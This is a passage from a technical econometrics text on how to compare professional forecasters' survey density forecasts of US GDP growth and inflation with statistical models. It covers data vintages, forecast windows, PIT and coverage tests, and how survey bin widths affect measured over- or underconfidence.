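The large errors appear from the August round on. Suppose 59 of the 60 errors have a typical size of 0.9 points, as in the first example, and the other is 10 points. That one error raises the standard deviation from 0.90 to 1.57. A real collapse affects several overlapping errors, so the increase would be larger. With a 60-round window, the first of these errors would widen the density until the second quarter of 2035 and then drop out all at once. Analysts who exclude 2020 have to decide how likely another such year is.

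A model based on revisions reacts in the same survey round, because the May data already include the forecasters' drastic cuts to their second-quarter forecasts. In the Clark–Ganics–Mertens model, uncertainty about GDP growth and unemployment rose to record levels in 2020 and then fell, but at the end of 2023 it was still above its pre-pandemic level.

Clark and colleagues compare their model's bands with those of the Federal Reserve, which are based on 20 years of forecast errors. The model's bands for growth and unemployment are usually narrower, but they temporarily became much wider in 2020. For inflation, the model's bands widened and then narrowed again, while the Federal Reserve's widened gradually and with some delay. The Federal Reserve's bands also widened late, and only a little, after the 2007–2009 recession.

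The original Clark–McCracken–Mertens model can also overreact to one extreme quarter. Its volatility has no normal level to return to, so that quarter raises the expected spread at every later horizon. The later models let volatility drift back to its average, and the fat tails of the 2024 version should help with isolated shocks like the lockdowns.

Respondents' own probabilities, reported as histograms, offer another check. Tilting to the histograms had its largest effect early in the pandemic, when it reduced the rise in the model's uncertainty, even though the wider growth bins introduced that spring would tend to raise the uncertainty respondents reported. Forecasters knew that lockdowns had caused the collapse and could judge how long they might last, while the model used only the size of the revisions. An analyst who usually ignores the histograms therefore has good reason to look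 at them in such a quarter.

The Krüger–Plett intervals do not react at all. When Krüger and Plett estimated them without the data for 2020, the errors of forecasts made before mid-March that year fell far below the intervals for both German and US growth. Some forecasts made in the middle of the year were too pessimistic by an unusually large margin. US inflation errors for 2020 mostly stayed inside the intervals. Including 2020 in the estimation would widen the intervals for every other year.

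## Putting the survey and the model on the same terms

A statistical model's forecast can be compared with any of the survey densities built so far, but the comparison is fair only if both forecasts concern the same quantity, use the same information and are evaluated against the same outcome. A mismatch in any of these can make forecasters look overconfident or unusually skilful when they are neither.

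### The quantity and the window

One survey round contains several figures that an analyst could loosely call the forecast for the coming year. The table uses medians from the Philadelphia Fed's *Forecasters Predict Slightly Higher Growth in 2025 and 2026* (2025), the release for the November 2025 round. The four-quarter figures, and the Q4/Q4 figures for GDP and its price index, come from chaining the quarterly medians.

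| Definition | Real GDP growth | GDP price inflation | CPI inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual average, 2025 to 2026 | 1.8 | 2.6 | not asked |
| Q4/Q4, 2026 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Four quarters to 2026Q3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Unlike the GDP price index, the CPI covers only what households buy and includes imports. In this round, the density from a model estimated on the CPI would differ from the survey's GDP price histograms by about 0.3 points even if the model's forecasts and the panel's were completely consistent. An analyst who compared the two might report that forecasters underestimate inflation.

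For GDP growth, the three definitions have similar centres in this calm round, but their spreads can be very different. If quarters are independent, as in the earlier calculation, an accurate current-year density in November is an eighth as wide as one for the coming four quarters. Someone who compared the panel's current-year density with a model's four-quarter density would conclude that the panel was eight times as confident as the model.

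The window's starting point also needs checking. Ganics and colleagues start theirs after the last quarter with data, while the Philadelphia Fed publishes a "one-year-ahead" inflation series that starts after the survey quarter. The windows share three quarters and usually give similar numbers. But in the May 2020 round, a GDP window that starts after the last quarter with data includes the second-quarter collapse, while one that starts after the survey quarter begins at the low point and includes the rebound.

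The label "one year ahead" is not enough to match survey and model forecasts, because the year can be counted from different quarters. In the ECB survey, the GDP target one year after the latest observation is only two quarters after the survey quarter, so *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* calls the survey's prediction a two-quarter-ahead forecast. A model forecasting four quarters ahead from the survey quarter would be at a clear disadvantage against it.

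### What each side knew

The Philadelphia Fed records the deadline of each round but not the day each panelist answered. The deadline is a sensible cut-off for the model's data because most answers arrive in the last few days, according to the bank's FAQ page. By then, panelists normally have the BEA's first GDP estimate for the previous quarter and the employment report for the current quarter's first month, which almost always comes out between the mailing of the form and the deadline. The Philadelphia Fed is unsure of the exact timing of rounds before mid-1990, so the model's data can only approximately match what panelists knew in the 1980s.

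A model that uses only quarterly data has no information after the previous quarter, while survey forecasters see news up to the deadline. Suppose this news removes half the variance of current-quarter growth, and that quarters are independent with variance *s*². The variance for the coming four quarters then falls from 4*s*² to 3.5*s*², which lowers the standard deviation by only 6 percent. In November's current-year forecast, only the current quarter is still open, so the same news lowers the standard deviation by 29 percent. A survey may therefore beat a quarterly model at short horizons because of fresher data rather than better judgement.

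In *Model and Survey Estimates of the Term Structure of US Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, Clements and Galvão (2017) close most of this gap with a mixed data sampling (MIDAS) regression, which predicts a quarterly or annual figure from monthly and daily data. For a November forecast, they use GDP up to the third quarter, and monthly indicators and daily share prices up to the end of October. They condense the monthly indicators, which include employment, retail sales and industrial production, into a single index.

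Even this match is approximate. October figures for industrial production and housing often come out around the middle of November, so the model may sometimes have used data that the panel lacked. But panelists could see share prices from early November, which the model leaves out.

Researchers can also give the model too much information. The easiest way is to estimate it on today's GDP series, cut off at the forecast date. Even the figures before that date include years of later revisions. Choosing the model's variables or lag length after looking at the whole sample has a similar effect but is harder to spot.

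A missing release can cause the same error even in a careful study. The government shutdown in autumn 2025 delayed the first estimate of third-quarter GDP, as Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release* reported. When the panel answered the fourth-quarter survey by November 11, it had the CPI and interest rates for the third quarter but had to forecast GDP. A program that always uses "data up to the previous quarter" would give the model a GDP number that no panelist had.

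For that round, the model should also simulate the missing quarter, 2025Q3. Growth from 2025Q3 to 2026Q3 depends only on growth in the four quarters after that, so the analyst can drop the first simulated rate from each path. Annual-average growth in 2025 or 2026 also depends on growth in the missing quarter, so the analyst has to keep the first rate when calculating it.

### Which version of the outcome

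Growth is a ratio of two levels, and both must come from the same data vintage. For the 1981Q3 round, Ganics and colleagues need growth from 1981Q2 to 1982Q2. They take both levels from the data available in 1982Q3, when the BEA first published the 1982Q2 level.

Suppose instead that an analyst divides the newly published level four quarters later, 20,502, by the starting level as published at the time of the survey, 20,000, and gets growth of 2.5 percent. But the statistical office has since revised the starting level to 20,100, so true growth was 2.0 percent. For a normal forecast centred on 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.9, the mistake moves the PIT from 0.50 to 0.71. If the office has also changed the base year and now puts the starting level at 22,000, the error is about 10 percentage points larger and easy to notice.

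The same rule applies to the survey's point forecasts, because panelists forecast GDP and its price index as levels. In *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?*, Clements (2012) calculates a current-year growth forecast by adding the forecast quarters to the published ones and dividing by the previous year's total. The published figures all come from the vintage available at the survey date. Each vintage in the Philadelphia Fed's real-time data set uses the same index and base year as the survey round from that date.

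It is less clear which release should count as the outcome. Ganics and colleagues use the first, partly because other research has found that panelists predict early releases better than later ones. Clark and colleagues use the data available two quarters after the target quarter, as do Clements and Galvão. The argument for an early release is that later revisions are largely unpredictable, so including them adds noise to all forecast errors, though this may not change which of two models performs better.

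The choice of data release matters much more for judging whether a density has the right width. Clements and Galvão compared the average spread of panelists' histograms with the typical error of the point forecasts, for target years from 1983 to 2014. For output growth at the three shortest horizons, the spread was larger than the typical error measured against the early release, so the histograms looked too wide. But it was smaller than the error measured against the data as they stood in 2016, which made the same histograms look too narrow. For inflation, the within-year histograms were too wide by either standard.

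Nobody knows which data release panelists have in mind, so an early release is the reasonable default. But a finding about the width of short-horizon growth densities is hard to trust unless it also holds for revised data.

### From simulated quarters to four-quarter growth

Ganics and colleagues compare their survey densities with forecasts from a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), and its set-up is a good example to follow in such comparisons. The BVAR includes quarterly growth in real GDP and in the GDP price index, the unemployment rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate. Each equation predicts one series from the last four quarters of all four series, so it has 16 coefficients plus a constant. Sixty quarters of data are too few to estimate that many coefficients well, so a Bayesian prior pulls them towards simple default values. The model also lets the typical size of the shocks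 change over time.

For the 1997Q4 round, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the model on 60 quarters ending in 1997Q3, using GDP and price data as they stood in 1997Q4.
2. Simulate paths for the four quarters from 1997Q4 to 1998Q3. After 20,000 warm-up draws, Ganics and colleagues simulate 80,000 and keep every eighth, which leaves 10,000 paths.
3. Convert each path into growth over the four quarters.
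4. Use the 10,000 growth rates as the forecast density.

The model measures quarterly growth as 100 times the change in the logarithm, so the conversion in step 3 is

100 × [exp((*y*₁ + *y*₂ + *y*₃ + *y*₄)/100) − 1]

A path of 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6 adds up to 1.2 and gives growth of 1.21 percent.

The analyst must convert whole simulated paths before calculating percentiles. Suppose quarterly growth is independent across quarters, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5. The 10th percentile of a single quarter is about −0.14. Adding four of these gives −0.56, wrongly suggesting a serious risk of a shrinking economy. The 10th percentile of the four-quarter sum is actually 0.72, because four bad quarters in a row are much rarer than one. If bad quarters tend to follow each other, the simulated paths already reflect this.

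The resulting density covers the same four quarters as the survey mixture, and Ganics and colleagues compare both with the same first-release outcomes. One remaining difference is that the BVAR has no data from the survey quarter, so survey forecasters have about half a quarter of extra news. An analyst could reduce this advantage by adding monthly data to the model, or by tilting it to an outside forecast of the current quarter, as Krueger, Clark and Ravazzolo did.

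The survey density also has weights that Ganics and colleagues estimated to improve its calibration, while the BVAR's density goes into the comparison as it is. If the survey wins, some of the credit may belong to this recalibration. A stricter test would recalibrate the model's density on the same 60 rounds, or would also include a survey density with fixed weights. (Ganics and colleagues do include one, the overlap mixture, though it has problems of its own.)

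### Sorting the model's paths into the survey's bins

An analyst can also leave the survey alone and convert the model's forecast to match it. Clark and colleagues do this for the next calendar year and beyond. Number the quarters of the current year 1 to 4 and those of the next year 5 to 8, and let *Y* be the level of GDP. Next year's annual-average growth is then

100 × [(*Y*₅ + *Y*₆ + *Y*₇ + *Y*₈) / (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + *Y*₃ + *Y*₄) − 1]

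The calculation uses the vintage that panelists had for quarters with published data and the model's simulations for the other quarters. It is exact, so it does not need the approximation with seven quarterly weights.

In this example, the survey round is in the third quarter, and GDP was 100.0 in the first quarter and 100.5 in the second. The table shows five invented GDP paths for the six remaining quarters.

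| Path | Quarterly growth, Q3 of this year to Q4 of next | Next year's annual-average growth | Survey bin | Growth over the coming four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 in every quarter | 2.02 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Dip, then recovery | −0.5, −0.5, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 1.48 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Boom, then standstill | 1.0, 1.0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.37 | 0.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Strong | 0.8 in every quarter | 3.16 | 2.5 to 3.9 | 3.2 |
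| Later slump | 0.3, 0, −0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.5 | −0.48 | −1.5 to −0.1 | −0.7 |

The model's histogram therefore has 20 percent in the bin from 2.5 to 3.9, 40 percent in the bin from 1.5 to 2.4, and 20 percent in each of the next two bins down. With thousands of paths instead of five, the shares become smooth enough to compare bin by bin with the panel's probabilities.

The steady path and the boom path have the same growth over the coming four quarters but fall into different survey bins. The analyst therefore has to simulate whole paths and can't just sort a four-quarter density into those bins.

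The second path's growth of 1.48 falls in the gap between the printed bin limits of 1.4 and 1.5. Clark and colleagues set the edge at the midpoint of such gaps, here 1.45, which puts this path in the upper bin. An edge at 1.5 would put it in the lower bin. Either rule is defensible, but the analyst must use the same rule when assigning the outcome to a bin.

Clements and Galvão instead use their model to predict only the part of annual growth that has not yet been published, weighting each quarter by its importance for the annual average, and then add the published part. In November, the model only has to predict the fourth quarter, which has a weight of ¼. This method requires the seven-quarter approximation. When they tested the approximation on the survey's point forecasts, its typical errors were in most cases almost the same as those of the exact calculation.

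Like tilting, this method needs no fitted curve, no rule for the open bins and no weights for the two years. Binning also removes the same amount of detail from the survey and model forecasts. But bin width still affects the spreads panelists report and not the model's, so changing the bins can make the panel look more or less confident relative to the model.

The forecast horizon still changes from round to round, so the analyst has to report results separately for each survey quarter. If quarterly growth rates are independent, first-quarter rounds account for 60 percent of the total squared error of perfectly informed current-year forecasts, and fourth-quarter rounds for 2 percent. A single average over all rounds would therefore mostly reflect relative accuracy in the first-quarter rounds, and even a large advantage in the fourth-quarter rounds would barely affect it.

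Grouping the rounds leaves few observations. Clements and Galvão have 32 target years at each of eight horizons, and the results for the eight horizons are not independent because they share the same 32 outcomes. Grouping also doesn't give the risk of low growth over the next four quarters, which a policymaker may want to know. It is best for testing the histograms themselves, but a converted survey density is more useful to someone who needs a forecast.

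### One forecaster, a panel or a pool of models

The consensus histogram includes disagreement between panelists, which a single model's forecast does not. In the earlier example, Anna and Ben each had a standard deviation of 0.35, while their consensus had one of 0.61. Compared with a model forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5, the consensus looks less certain, even though each forecaster looks more certain.

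Averaging also improves accuracy. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, proves that for a whole family of scores, which includes the squared error and the CRPS,

score of the pool = average score of its members − disagreement

where lower scores are better and the appropriate measure of disagreement depends on the score. The equation holds for every possible outcome. For the squared error, disagreement is the variance of the members' means, which is 0.25 for Anna and Ben:

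| Outcome | Anna's squared error (mean 2.25) | Ben's squared error (mean 3.25) | Average | Consensus squared error (mean 2.75) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 4.0 | 3.0625 | 0.5625 | 1.8125 | 1.5625 | 0.25 |

Ganics et al. and Clark et al. both compare a consensus with single models, so only the survey benefits from averaging in their results. This is not a problem for a central bank that only wants the best available density, since it can average over a panel with no extra effort. But a more accurate consensus does not show that a typical forecaster beats the model. Averaging several models in the same way would also improve accuracy, because their forecasts differ.

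To make the comparison more even, the analyst can either compare the consensus with a pool of models or compare the model's score with the average score of individual panelists. If all panelists used the same bins, Krüger's equation gives this average as the consensus score plus disagreement.

Pooling also affects the test of whether forecast distributions are the right width. Krüger shows that if each forecaster's stated variance matches their average squared error, the variance of the pooled distribution exceeds the average squared error of its mean by twice the average disagreement. Suppose forecasters' variances and squared errors both average 0.5, and disagreement averages 0.1. The pooled distribution then has an average variance of 0.6, but the average squared error of its mean is only 0.4. An analyst who saw only the pooled distribution would call the forecasters underconfident, although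 each had judged their own uncertainty correctly.

Clements and Galvão measure the survey's uncertainty by averaging the standard deviations of individual histograms. They compare this average with the errors of the consensus point forecast and with those of individual panelists, in case the consensus is more accurate than a typical panelist. In their data, both comparisons gave the same overall result.

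Comparing individual forecasters requires people who answer the survey regularly. The ECB panel has more than 100 members, but because people join and leave, *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function* treats only 14 as separate forecasters. Those 14 may forecast better or worse than members who answer less regularly, so results for them may not hold for the whole panel.

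### Checklist

Before calculating any scores, the analyst should:

- write down the series, the definition of growth, and the first and last quarter of the window
- end the model's data at the survey deadline, and check that each release had actually come out by then
- estimate the model on the data vintage of that date, with settings chosen without looking at later outcomes
- choose one release as the outcome, and take both levels from the same vintage
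- convert each simulated path before calculating percentiles or bin probabilities
- for calendar-year targets, use that round's bin edges and keep the four survey quarters apart
- compare a consensus with a pool of models, or a typical respondent with a single model
- recalibrate both forecasts or neither

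## Checking the density against what happened

Once the survey density and the outcome refer to the same target and data vintage, an analyst can test whether the stated probabilities were right. Probability integral transforms (PITs) show the shape of any error in the density, coverage shows how often intervals contained the outcome, and comparing spreads with realised errors shows how much forecasters overstated or understated uncertainty.

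### Reading a set of PITs

A calibrated forecaster's PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The next table shows how they change when the density is wrong in one particular way, over a long run of normal forecasts.

| Density | PIT 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
| Half as wide as it should be | 37% | 13% | 13% | 37% |
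| Right width, centred half a standard deviation too low | 12% | 19% | 26% | 43% |

If a density is too wide, the histogram of its probability integral transforms has a hump in the middle, because outcomes seldom fall in the density's tails. If it is too narrow, the histogram is U-shaped. A biased density gives a sloped histogram, which rises to the right if outcomes tend to be higher than forecast.

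The two middle columns add up to the coverage of the central 50 percent interval, which is 82 percent for the wide density, 26 percent for the narrow one and 45 percent for the biased one. Low coverage can therefore come from a wrong centre as well as from too little spread. A density centred too low in one decade and too high in the next will produce a U shape even if its width is right.

### Testing for evenness

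With 40 independent PITs, the share in any quarter of the range has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a share of 18 or 32 percent is little evidence of miscalibration. A formal test compares the unevenness of the PITs with what a calibrated forecaster would produce by chance. The usual tests use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises measures, introduced earlier as possible criteria for the weights.

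Another method, from Berkowitz, converts each PIT into the standard normal value with that cumulative probability. A PIT of 0.5 becomes 0, and a PIT of 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the forecasts are calibrated and do not overlap, the converted values have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation from one forecast to the next. A single test can check all three properties.

In *Probability Distributions or Point Predictions?*, Clements applied this test and a separate test of normality to every US panelist with at least ten histograms at a given horizon. About half failed at least one test at the 10 percent level. If all had been calibrated, at most a fifth should have failed, and with so few answers per person the tests were unlikely to detect small faults. The PITs also showed signs of pessimism. In first-quarter rounds, growth too often landed in the top quarter of panelists' distributions,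 and in later rounds inflation tended to land low.

The fitted curves could have caused some of these failures, so Clements looked separately at outcomes close to a bin edge, where the PIT hardly depends on the curve. There were too few such outcomes to test each panelist.

### Overlapping forecasts

These tests need further care when forecasts for four quarters ahead are published every quarter. A collapse in output in a single quarter falls within the forecast windows of four successive rounds, so if no forecaster expected it, all four PITs will be near zero.

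Suppose quarterly surprises are independent and equally variable. Forecast errors then have a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring rounds, 0.5 between rounds two quarters apart and 0.25 between rounds three quarters apart. Over many rounds, the variance of the average error is

1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4

times what the formula for independent errors gives. For detecting bias, 90 quarterly rounds are worth only 22 or 23 independent ones. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level would reject an unbiased forecast about a third of the time.

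Coverage is less affected, because it ignores the direction of a miss and most of its size. Under the same assumptions, the correlations for a 50 percent interval are about 0.30, 0.11 and 0.02, and they raise the standard error by 36 percent.

The simplest remedy is to use one round per year. Clements did this by testing each survey quarter separately. With 90 rounds, this approach would leave only 22 or 23 in each test.

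With robust standard errors, a test can use all the rounds. The Newey–West formula adds the estimated covariance between rounds up to a chosen number of quarters apart, giving less weight to pairs that are further apart. Ganics and colleagues include one lag in their coverage tests because they found little correlation in whether successive outcomes fell inside the interval.

For the PITs they use a test that Rossi and Sekhposyan published in 2019, which gets its critical values from a block bootstrap:

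1. Summarise the unevenness of the PITs with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Cramér–von Mises measure.
2. Simulate the same measure 10,000 times, each time giving random weights to blocks of four consecutive rounds.
3. Take the share of simulated measures that exceed the actual one as the p-value.

The simulations keep neighbouring rounds together in a block, so they reproduce much of the clustering in the real PITs. The test also evaluates the densities as issued, including any errors in estimated weights or model parameters. But neither remedy adds information, and the p-values are approximate because there are so few separate years.

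### The early finding on inflation

Diebold, Tay and Wallis (1997), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts of Inflation*, were the first to draw wide attention to the calibration of the US histograms. They calculated PITs for the consensus histograms from first-quarter rounds. The panel had generally put too much probability on large negative inflation surprises. The later histograms were too wide, with too much probability on large surprises in either direction.

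They also found that inflation surprises were correlated from one year to the next, although forecasters eventually adapted. This correlation suggests that forecasters were slow to learn. Overlap between forecast periods can't explain it, since each first-quarter forecast of the current year is made after the previous year has ended.

Giordani and Söderlind objected that disagreement among forecasters widens a consensus histogram. They used individual histograms from first-quarter rounds between 1969 and 2001 and found that the intervals were too narrow rather than too wide, containing too few of the inflation outcomes.

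### One-year-ahead densities from 1998 to 2020

Ganics and colleagues tested their densities on 90 outcomes for four-quarter growth and inflation, from 1998Q3 to 2020Q4. In the tables, the revision model is the Clark–McCracken–Mertens model, and the mixtures use normal curves. An asterisk marks a coverage rate that differs from its nominal rate at the 10 percent significance level.

| GDP growth | PIT p-value, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | PIT p-value, Cramér–von Mises | 50% interval | 70% interval | 90% interval |
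|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, estimated weights | 0.54 | 0.46 | 46.7 | 66.7 | 76.7* |
| Mixture, overlap weights | 0.32 | 0.34 | 40.0* | 57.8* | 76.7* |
| BVAR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 47.7 | 68.9 | 85.6 |
| Past-error density | 0.05 | 0.08 | 65.6* | 75.6 | 91.1 |
| Revision model | 0.09 | 0.09 | 47.8 | 58.9* | 82.2 |

| GDP price inflation | PIT p-value, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | PIT p-value, Cramér–von Mises | 50% interval | 70% interval | 90% interval |
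|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, estimated weights | 0.17 | 0.12 | 51.1 | 68.9 | 85.6 |
| Mixture, overlap weights | 0.03 | 0.02 | 57.8 | 76.7 | 91.1 |
| BVAR | 0.18 | 0.30 | 40.0* | 57.8* | 77.8* |
| Past-error density | 0.12 | 0.09 | 61.1* | 76.7 | 95.6* |
| Revision model | 0.16 | 0.13 | 48.9 | 70.0 | 87.8 |

Only the mixtures with estimated weights pass every PIT test at the 10 percent level. The skew *t* versions give similar results. The weights were meant to achieve this, but the test is still informative because each density used only earlier outcomes. For growth, however, 21 of the 90 outcomes fell outside the 90 percent interval, when about nine should have, so the density understated the risk of extreme growth rates.

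For growth, the advantage over overlap weights at the 50 percent level is six outcomes, with 42 inside the interval compared with 36. The overlap mixture's 40.0 percent coverage has a p-value of 0.08. But if quarterly surprises are independent, one lag in the Newey–West formula allows for too little dependence, and accounting for it more fully would raise the p-value to about 0.16. Theory also gives reasons to expect overlap weights to produce too narrow a density, which strengthens the evidence against them.

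The shortfall is smaller than those reasons would lead us to expect. If the overlap mixture was centred correctly, its three coverage rates imply a spread of 73 to 78 percent of the correct one. The earlier calculation, which assumed accurately reported uncertainty, gave 58 to 68 percent. One likely explanation is that panelists' current-year histograms were too wide.

The BVAR results show why an analyst needs to check both coverage and PITs. For growth, the BVAR's coverage was acceptable but its PITs were clearly uneven, which can happen when too many of the misses fall on one side. For inflation, its PITs passed but too few outcomes fell inside its intervals. Those intervals seemed too narrow partly because the inflation forecasts were consistently too low before the Great Recession and too high afterwards.

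The past-error density for growth is also too wide in the centre. Its 50 percent interval held almost two-thirds of outcomes, while its 90 percent interval was about right. A few very large past errors can cause this because they widen the whole normal curve, including the centre, where most outcomes fall.

### Histogram spread against realised errors

The coverage results are for converted densities. Knüppel and Pavlova check the calendar-year histograms directly by comparing the average variance that panelists report with their average squared error.

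Let *z* be the outcome, μₙ and σₙ² the mean and variance of forecaster *n*'s histogram, and μ̄ the average of the means. If forecasters judge their uncertainty correctly, each σₙ² equals the expected value of (*z* − μₙ)². The error can be split into two parts:

*z* − μₙ = (*z* − μ̄) − (μₙ − μ̄)

After squaring and averaging over forecasters, the cross term disappears because the deviations μₙ − μ̄ sum to zero. This leaves

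average σₙ² = expected (*z* − μ̄)² + expected disagreement

The average reported variance should therefore equal disagreement plus the squared error of the consensus mean. Comparing it with the squared consensus error alone would make accurate forecasters look underconfident. The equality can also hold if some forecasters report too much uncertainty and others too little, and the biases cancel.

Knüppel and Pavlova average each term over the target years from 1983 to 2024, leaving out 2022 for inflation and 2020 for growth. In the table, the horizon is the number of quarters from the survey quarter to the last quarter of the target year. The needed spread is the square root of the sum of squared error and disagreement. The reported spread is adjusted to one-point bins using the elasticity of 0.56, and the figures here follow from the bin widths Knüppel and Pavlova derive.

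| Horizon | Inflation: squared error + disagreement | Needed spread | Reported spread | Growth: squared error + disagreement | Needed spread | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.06 + 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 2.37 + 0.56 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.98 + 0.41 | 1.18 | 0.81 | 1.96 + 0.61 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.82 + 0.30 | 1.06 | 0.78 | 1.79 + 0.49 | 1.51 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.51 + 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.36 + 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
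| 3 | 0.34 + 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.77 + 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.23 + 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.31 + 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.09 + 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.12 + 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.08 + 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.10 + 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The histograms are too narrow for both growth and inflation at horizons of three quarters or more, and the gap grows with the horizon. The three-quarter horizon is the first-quarter round's forecast for the current year. At seven quarters, panelists report 58 percent of the needed spread for growth and 67 percent for inflation. At horizons shorter than three quarters, the reported and needed spreads are close. The unadjusted spreads are slightly larger at every horizon but show the same pattern.

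The main problem is that the reported spread changes too little with the forecast horizon. For growth, the needed spread is about three times as large at seven quarters as at zero, while the reported spread only doubles.

### Bin widths that would close the gap

A single wider bin for all horizons would not solve this, because it would make the short-horizon histograms too wide. Knüppel and Pavlova therefore calculate a separate width for each horizon:

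width = (needed spread / reported spread)^(1/0.56)

For growth at seven quarters, the ratio is 1.73 and the width is 2.65 points. They then adjust the widths so that none increases as the horizon shortens, since respondents might find it odd if the current-year bins became wider between August and November. For growth, this replaces 0.96, 0.76 and 1.25 at the three shortest horizons with their average, 0.99. Finally, they round the widths to the nearest half point.

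| Horizon | Inflation, without 2022 | Inflation, all years | Growth, without 2020 | Growth, all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Their preferred widths, which exclude the extreme years, range from 1 to 2.5 points. With the current half-point price bins, the same formula gives an average reported spread of about 0.56 for inflation at a seven-quarter horizon, less than half the 1.22 implied by past errors.

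This proposal would offset one distortion with another. Wider bins would lead forecasters to spread their answers further without giving them a better idea of how wrong they might be. The proposal also depends on the elasticity still holding for bins as wide as 2.5 points, and on future uncertainty resembling the average since 1983. The calculation is still a useful measure of how far the present form is from producing histograms of the right width.

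### Overconfident or underconfident?

Clements (2012), in *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty*, compared the average standard deviation of panelists' histograms with the errors of their point forecasts for target years from 1983 to 2010. Panelists were overconfident about growth more than a year ahead, but underconfident about both growth and inflation within the year. The published version, Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty- Ex Ante and Ex Post*, reaches the same conclusion. Clements and Galvão found that models' estimates of uncertainty at short horizons were lower than panelists' and closer to the realised errors.

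In fourth-quarter rounds, panelists' histograms implied a 95 percent interval of ±1 point for the current year's growth, but about ±0.5 points around the consensus point forecast would have been enough. For inflation, their stated spread was about two and a half times the realised spread. When Clements centred each panelist's 50 percent interval for inflation on that person's point forecast, it contained the outcome 90 percent of the time. The histograms may be too wide because forecasters overlook how much of the annual average the published quarters already determine.

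Clements also tested individual forecasters by dividing each error by the stated standard deviation and checking whether the squares averaged 1. For current-year forecasts, after correcting for bias, the test indicated underconfidence in about two-thirds of cases for inflation and a third for growth. For next-year forecasts, it mostly indicated overconfidence, more often for growth than for inflation. These rejection rates are high for tests with about 14 forecasts each on average. Panelists who reported less uncertainty were no more accurate.

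*How Informative are the Subjective Density Forecasts of Macroeconomists?* also found that the quality of the densities varied widely among ECB panelists. Many of the densities can therefore be poor even when their average spread is close to the one needed.

Clements agrees with Knüppel and Pavlova about growth at long horizons. They differ most on inflation in first-quarter rounds for the current year, where Clements finds that the stated spread is roughly twice the realised error, while Knüppel and Pavlova find it too small.

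Much of the difference comes from the benchmark. Clements's headline comparison uses consensus errors and leaves out disagreement among forecasters. In Knüppel and Pavlova's data, the reported spread at that horizon is 0.70. This looks too wide compared with the consensus mean's typical error of 0.58, but too narrow once disagreement is added, which raises the needed spread to 0.80. In fourth-quarter rounds, disagreement makes up 0.19 of the total of 0.27.

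This can't be the whole explanation, because Clements found a similar pattern with the errors of individual forecasters. But those errors come from point forecasts, while Knüppel and Pavlova use histogram means, which Clements found less accurate. Wide bins and rounding make histogram means imprecise and probably also increase measured disagreement. The samples also differ, since Clements's ends in 2010.

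Both conclusions can be right, because a panelist's point forecast in November is more accurate than the mean of their histogram. The histogram is too wide for the error of the point forecast but about wide enough for the error of the mean.

### Conclusions that depend on bin width

Knüppel and Pavlova warn that bin widths can distort the conclusions of studies based on the US histograms. The effect is more serious for some studies than for others.

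Diebold and colleagues' finding that recent histograms were too wide is among the findings most exposed to the effect of bin width. The elasticity implies that the two-point bins used from 1981Q3 to 1991Q4 alone raised reported spreads by 47 percent, so some of the excess width may have come from the survey form.

Clements's finding of underconfidence about inflation in fourth-quarter rounds is safer. About a third of the target years in that sample had two-point bins and the rest one-point bins. If the underlying spread was similar throughout, using one-point bins in every year would lower the ratio of stated to realised spread from 2.5 to about 2.2, and half-point bins would lower it to about 1.5, still well above 1. For first-quarter rounds, half-point bins would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.2, which is too close to 1 to support a firm conclusion.

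The most robust result is that panelists were overconfident when forecasting growth more than a year ahead. The wide bins used before 1992 made them look less confident than they were, so correcting for bin width strengthens this result.

The results for one-year-ahead inflation mixtures combine rounds up to 2013, which used one-point bins, with later rounds, which used half-point bins. Average coverage could look good even if the intervals were too wide in the first period and too narrow in the second. Reporting coverage for each period would reveal this, although the later one contains only about seven separate years.

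### What 2020 and 2022 change

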